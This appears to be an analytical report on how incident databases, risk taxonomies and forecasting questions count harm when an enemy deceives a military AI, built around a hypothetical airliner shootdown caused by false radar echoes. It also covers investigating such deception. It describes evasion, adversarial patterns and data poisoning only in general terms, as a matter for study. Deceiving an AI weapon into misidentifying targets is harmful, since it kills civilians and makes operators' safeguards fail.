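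Lawyers are trying to settle some of these questions in the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts lead the project for the Lieber Institute at West Point. Drafting began in January 2025, and the institute expects the project to run into 2027, though the National University of Singapore's international law center gives 2028 as the manual's date. Kwik is on the drafting team and has separate funding for a project on defenses against enemy AI.

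The manual's organizers intend it to explain existing law and record a range of reasonable views, so it may set out several tests without choosing one. At the Singapore workshop in April 2026, participants could not agree on whether existing rules on commanders' responsibility work when people and machines share decisions. Samuel White also raised data poisoning in peacetime, which the law of war doesn't cover, and found that the rules on sovereignty, intervention and the use of force give only partial guidance. Someone who corrupts a model years before it misidentifies a bus may therefore have acted when few clear rules applied.

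## Accident or enemy action: how incident records and forecasts count it

When an enemy deceives a military AI into firing on the wrong target, the people who compile records of AI incidents have to decide whether to count the event as an AI failure, a hostile act, both or neither. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what an AI "incident" is.

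A hypothetical case shows how much the existing schemes differ. An air-defense battery guards a port during a war. Its software joins radar echoes into tracks, and a learned model labels each track. An opponent transmits false echoes that imitate a cruise missile heading for the port. The false track crosses the path of an airliner, and the software attaches the airliner's echoes to it but keeps the label "cruise missile". The officer has less than a minute to decide, sees only the track and the label, and approves the shot. The interceptor homes in on the airliner, the only real aircraft there, and kills 150 people. The opponent may have wanted the battery to hit the airliner, or only to waste a missile.

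### Schemes that start from the harm

If the battery were American, the Department of Defense would class the shootdown as both a failure and an unintended engagement, because it counts enemy deception as a cause of failure. But the department's directive might not apply if the tracking software belonged to a separate network that only recommended targets.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a broader definition, given in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) and repeated in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An event is an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, such as injury to people or damage to property. The definition has no test of intent, so the airliner counts whatever the opponent wanted. The airliner also counts if the software worked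 as designed, because harm from the "use" of AI is enough.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reports about harm from AI. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell its editors to include harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced". But the AI must have made a difference, so editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. In the invented case it would not have, because the software joined the airliner to the false track. If an older radar with fixed rules would have made the same mistake, an editor could reasonably leave the event out. That would exclude many deceptions of navigation receivers and radar processing.

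The database has fields for the system's developer, its deployer and the people harmed, but none for someone who deceives the system from outside. The guide lists attackers among the possible deployers, since an attacker may have used the AI to do harm, but the opponent in the invented case never used the battery. An editor would have to list both sides as deployers of the battery, or mention the opponent only in the description, where a search by deployer would not find them.

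A refusal to fire would probably go unrecorded. Atherton and McGregor count a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, which excludes a safeguard that worked as designed. They also allow human operators to be part of the "system", so an officer who spotted the deception and held fire would look like a working safeguard. The database could collect cases where human review failed but few where it succeeded, so nobody could use it to estimate how often operators catch induced errors. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* uses a wider definition that would include the refusal, because the event could have caused harm.

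### Schemes that look for a culprit

Many writers divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, and accidents as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. The opponent in the invented case was malicious but used a radio transmitter, not an AI system. The battery behaved in a way its owners never intended. Taken literally, these definitions make the shootdown an accident, even if the opponent planned the deaths.

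Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the categories of accident and misuse both direct attention to the last step before the harm. They add a third category, structural risk, which comes from the incentives and pressures around a technology. In their example, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in 2018. The car detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. An air force might likewise let a missile battery fire on weak evidence because enemy missiles arrive so fast. Catching an opponent who fooled the battery would not stop the next one from doing the same, because the battery would still fire on weak evidence.

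Negligence is also hard to classify. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent harm between accident and misuse. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that calling something an accident doesn't have to excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. On that view, shooting down the airliner could be called an accident, and an air force that had skipped its tests could still be blamed.

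*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them by cause. Each risk gets one entry for the entity behind it (human, AI or other) and one for intent. The airliner case could be entered under any of the three entities, because a human sent the false echoes, the AI applied the wrong label, and "other" includes harm that arises from the interaction of the two. "Other" fits best, and 21 per cent of the coded risks are in that category.

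Automatic classification of real incidents rarely names a cause other than AI or humans. The AI Incident Database shows 988 incidents sorted by "main cause" under an earlier version of the scheme, with 699 attributed to AI, 281 to humans and only 8 to anything else. Software would probably file the airliner case under AI or human, and either label would leave out the other's role.

Under the scheme's entry for intent, a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but the entry does not specify whose goal. If an opponent deceives a missile battery into hitting an airliner, the deployer did not expect that outcome, but an opponent who wanted the airliner hit did. An opponent who only wanted the battery to waste a missile deceived it on purpose but killed the passengers by mistake.

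In practice, "intentional" usually seems to mean that somebody used AI against other people. The database marks 416 of the 988 incidents (42 per cent) as intentional, and 283 belong to the domain of malicious actors and misuse. In a separate tracker run by the MIT AI Risk Repository, about half of the incidents are intentional, and the AI involved was most often meant for making deepfake videos. Classifying the airliner case as intentional would put a deceived weapon in the same category as scams and deepfakes.

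Two security catalogs are organized around attacks instead. The US standards agency NIST, in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguishes evasion, in which a crafted input fools a finished model, from data poisoning. ATLAS, from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, lists the techniques attackers use against AI systems. An adversarial pattern on a bus would fit both catalogs. The false echoes fit less well, because they deceived the radar's signal processing before any learned model received the track. Neither catalog would cover the same shootdown if no attacker were involved.

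| Scheme | Rule | The airliner | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Force against people or objects that commanders "did not intend to be the targets" | Failure and unintended engagement | American weapon systems only |
| OECD | AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm | Incident | No exemption in the definition |
| Atherton and McGregor | Alleged harm or near harm "where an AI system is implicated" | Incident, if the AI made the difference | No exemption in the guide |
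| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | "AI systems behaving in unintended ways" | Accident, possibly with structural causes | Military AI is one of their examples |
| Slattery and colleagues | "An expected outcome from pursuing a goal" | Intentional or not, depending on whose goal | Includes a category for weapons |

The MIT tracker also rates each incident by its risk level under the European Union's AI Act. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, so none of those levels properly applies to the battery.

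### What the first reports leave out

The OECD's monitor finds incidents by searching the news for events connected with AI. Language models then classify each event and its articles, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event.

Four days is a short time for investigating a shootdown. The first articles about the airliner might not mention AI, in which case the monitor would not select the event. If reporters revealed the software's role a month later, the monitor might list the shootdown as new. It might list the shootdown again if they later revealed the false echoes. The AI Incident Database handles slow investigations better because its editors attach later reports to the original entry and can revise or remove that entry if the evidence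 for AI involvement is discredited.

Better classifiers would not catch a deception that incident reports missed. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which eight language models and two human reviewers classified ten incidents. Every model agreed with the reviewers' final labels on cause more often than the reviewers had at first agreed with each other. But the models and reviewers all worked only from the published reports, so they could all agree on the wrong cause if those reports left out a deception.

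### Forecasts of a first AI disaster

Forecasters who predict a first serious AI disaster need a resolution rule, which determines afterward whether the prediction came true. Small differences in the rule's wording would change whether the airliner counts. The three questions below are invented, and each is about an event that kills at least 100 people before 2030.

The first question is whether there was an "AI malfunction". An engineer could argue that the software processed false data correctly and never malfunctioned, but under the Pentagon's definition of failure the answer would probably be yes. The second is whether there was an "AI accident, excluding deliberate attacks". It resolves to no if investigators prove the deception and to yes if they never discover it, so the result would depend on how well the opponent hid it. It is also unclear whether "deliberate" refers to the deception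 or to the deaths. The third is whether the AI Incident Database lists such an event. This would be simpler to check, but the database records allegations without ruling on them, so one credible news report might be enough for a yes.

Differences in wording can look like disagreements about AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of at least one spontaneous disaster and, independently, a 5 per cent chance of at least one induced disaster. The chance of either is:

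> 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%

The same person would then answer 10 per cent if the question excludes induced errors and 14.5 per cent if it includes them.

The closing date also matters. The Pentagon had still not published its findings nine months after the strike on the Minab school, so a question that closed at the end of the year would often have to resolve before anyone knew the cause. A workable rule would name who decides, allow time for an investigation, and specify how the question resolves if the cause stays unknown.

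Warnings are harder to score than forecasts. Gallego warned of deliberately triggered incidents but gave no probability or date for them. And any scoring rule that covers only accidents would count an incident that confirmed his warning as a miss.

### Evidence that an enemy caused the error

The deployer usually holds the best evidence. The Department of Defense requires weapons to have data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and calls for collecting system data after initial operational tests, but its directive does not specify which recordings a battery must keep after a shot.

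The raw radar signal is the most useful recording. It might show that a set of echoes all came from one direction or repeated the same small flaw, as copied pulses can, but even a clear recording of copied pulses doesn't identify the sender. If the battery saved only finished tracks, investigators would see the track of a missile that never existed and could not tell whether an enemy, ordinary interference or a software bug had created it. In 2003 the Patriot's false missile track came from radar interference, with no enemy involved.

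Investigators also need the exact version of the model used in the shootdown, with its threshold and settings, because developers may have retrained it since, and the new version might reject the same echoes. If the original version repeats the error on the original data, a temporary display fault is an unlikely explanation, but this test alone doesn't show what caused the error.

To find the cause, investigators can replay the recording with the suspected false echoes removed. If the software now labels the airliner correctly, the error depended on those echoes. But a single replay can mislead when there are two causes. Suppose the airliner's transponder had also failed, and the software reports a missile only when the score is at least 0.80. The table gives invented scores for two versions of this case.

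| Recording | Score if both causes were needed | Score if either was enough |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Without the false echoes | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| With a working transponder | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| With both changes | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In the right-hand column, removing only the false echoes leaves the score above the threshold. An investigator who tested only the echoes would conclude that the deception was irrelevant, and one who tested only the transponder would conclude that the transponder was irrelevant. The error disappears only when both are corrected, so investigators have to test the suspected causes separately and together.

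To replay a camera image without the pattern on a bus's roof, investigators have to fill the space with something else, which can itself change the model's score. Trying many ordinary roofs would reduce this problem. Investigators could also replace the pattern with thousands of random designs. If almost none of them led the model to classify the bus as a launcher, the original pattern's effect was probably not a coincidence. Still, its designer might have computed it for a different model or purpose, such as confusing shop cameras, and the bus driver might have chosen it for its looks.

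A replay also reproduces only the software's output. The officer who approved the shot can't make the decision again without knowing the outcome. Investigators could show the display to other crews, but those crews would not be under attack.

Recovered equipment can connect the deception to a source. A dummy or transmitter found near the scene shows that somebody brought it there. A transmitter's stored settings might also match the recorded echoes, but without a match, the transmitter could have been switched off at the time. Parts and markings suggest a manufacturer, but armies buy, capture and copy each other's equipment, and someone could have planted what was found.

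Recordings from other ships, aircraft or radar stations are harder for the deployer to fake. They can confirm that the false signal existed, and investigators can estimate where it came from if two stations measured its direction. At a distance of 100 kilometres, an error of one degree shifts the estimate by about 1.7 kilometres, so the estimate may identify a coast but not a particular unit. Even an exact position may not show who was responsible. An analyst traced the November interference over Stockholm to a ship, but who controlled the ship was still unknown.

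None of this proves that the opponent wanted the airliner hit. Orders, messages, rehearsals or timing would be better evidence of intent. If the airliner took off 40 minutes late and the false track also appeared 40 minutes late, the opponent was probably not just trying to make the other side waste missiles. A false track that appeared every evening, whatever was in the sky, would suggest the opponent didn't care who got hurt.

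### What each side gains from the label

The deployer might prefer to call the shootdown an attack, because that moves blame from the crew, the commanders and the manufacturer to the enemy. But doing so also means admitting that an enemy can steer the deployer's weapons, which may encourage others to try, and it creates pressure to retaliate. Calling the shootdown an accident lets the deployer apologize and pay compensation without a wider war, but the deployer may then be asked why it used such an unreliable system to guard a port.

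Gallego's letter suggests that calling such an incident an attack would not fully excuse whoever fielded the weapon, since he described adversaries triggering incidents by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". He also asked whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory. A host government that first learned of such a weapon after it shot down an airliner would be unlikely to accept the argument that an enemy had deceived the weapon.

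An opponent that wants to separate the deployer from its hosts needs the public to believe the incident was an accident, so that the hosts blame the deployer. Silence also keeps the method secret so that the opponent can use it again. An opponent more interested in prestige may claim responsibility, as the Iranian pilots did when they said their raid had caused the shootdowns over Kuwait. Claims and denials of responsibility are therefore both weak evidence of whether a deception took place.

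The country that lost the airliner may not want to join the war, but if it accepts that the shootdown was an attack, its citizens may expect it to respond. Calling the shootdown an accident lets it stay out of the war and still demand compensation from the deployer.

It is hard to tell how much calling a shootdown an accident affects escalation. Tension eased after President Putin attributed the loss of the Il-20 to accidents, but he may have already decided to avoid a confrontation and chosen his words accordingly. An experiment could isolate the effect of the label by giving officials identical facts about a shootdown and changing only what it is called. Until investigators have the recordings, the safest public statement is that the cause is unknown, although a government may find that difficult to maintain when victims' angry relatives are on television.

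### Three ways to count

Suppose a record contains 20 cases in which weapons guided or advised by AI hit the wrong people. Investigators find that enemy deception caused four, rule it out in ten and can't determine the cause of six. A record-keeper could exclude errors caused by deception, include them, or record machine error, enemy cause and enemy intent separately.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
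| Exclude induced errors | 10 to 16 cases, depending on how the record treats the six unexplained ones |
| Include induced errors | 20 cases |
| Record each element separately | 20 machine errors; enemy cause in 4, none in 10, unknown in 6; enemy intent recorded for each of the 4 |

Excluding induced errors makes sense for someone who wants to know how often AI fails on its own. If an enemy doubles its attempts at deception, the total for all errors may rise even though the software has improved. Excluding induced errors also avoids describing a planned killing as a technical mishap, which may be what the deceiver wanted.

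Excluding attacks from the count often gives the deployer a reason to blame an enemy, and the deployer holds most of the evidence. If it persuaded the record-keeper to reclassify five of the ten spontaneous errors as attacks, its apparent number of failures would fall by half. Exclusion also leaves out cases that better engineering could have prevented.

Counting every case removes that temptation. The total stays at 20 whatever the investigators find, and the record can list a case before anyone knows its cause. Counting this way also matches the Pentagon's view that a weapon fooled by a decoy has failed. But a developer can't tell from a single total whether to retrain a model, replace a receiver or look for a transmitter, and nobody can tell from it whether AI is becoming safer. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety without knowing how much people use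 the systems. In war, anyone making that comparison would also need to know how often enemies try to deceive them.

With separate entries for machine error, enemy cause and intent, a record-keeper could log the airliner as a machine error on the first day, add the enemy cause after the replay, and leave intent unknown for years. Anyone could then count errors with or without those the enemy induced. The record would have to define intent as the enemy's wish to hit those particular people, since the deception itself is always deliberate.

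The AI Incident Database already stores several classifications side by side. One has a field for "Known AI Technical Failure", and another records the probable level of intent. The MIT tracker's developers have suggested having a model score the relevance of every category instead of choosing one. The airliner case could then score highly as both a security attack and a lack of robustness.

This approach takes more work and leaves many entries blank. In the field for probable intent, the AI Incident Database lists 72 accidents, 4 deliberate or expected events and 24 unclear ones, and wartime cases would probably be less clear. Reviewers may also disagree, so completed entries could hide how little is known. In the MIT test, two experts who read the same reports reached only "fair" agreement on the severity of harm, with a score of 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

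It is best for a database to have separate entries for accidental errors, errors induced by an enemy, and errors of unknown cause, because recording "unknown" is more useful than building a guess into the total. For a forecasting question, which has to resolve yes or no, it is better to include induced errors, because the result then doesn't depend on whether a deceiver was caught. A second question can cover whether investigators will attribute the disaster to an enemy.
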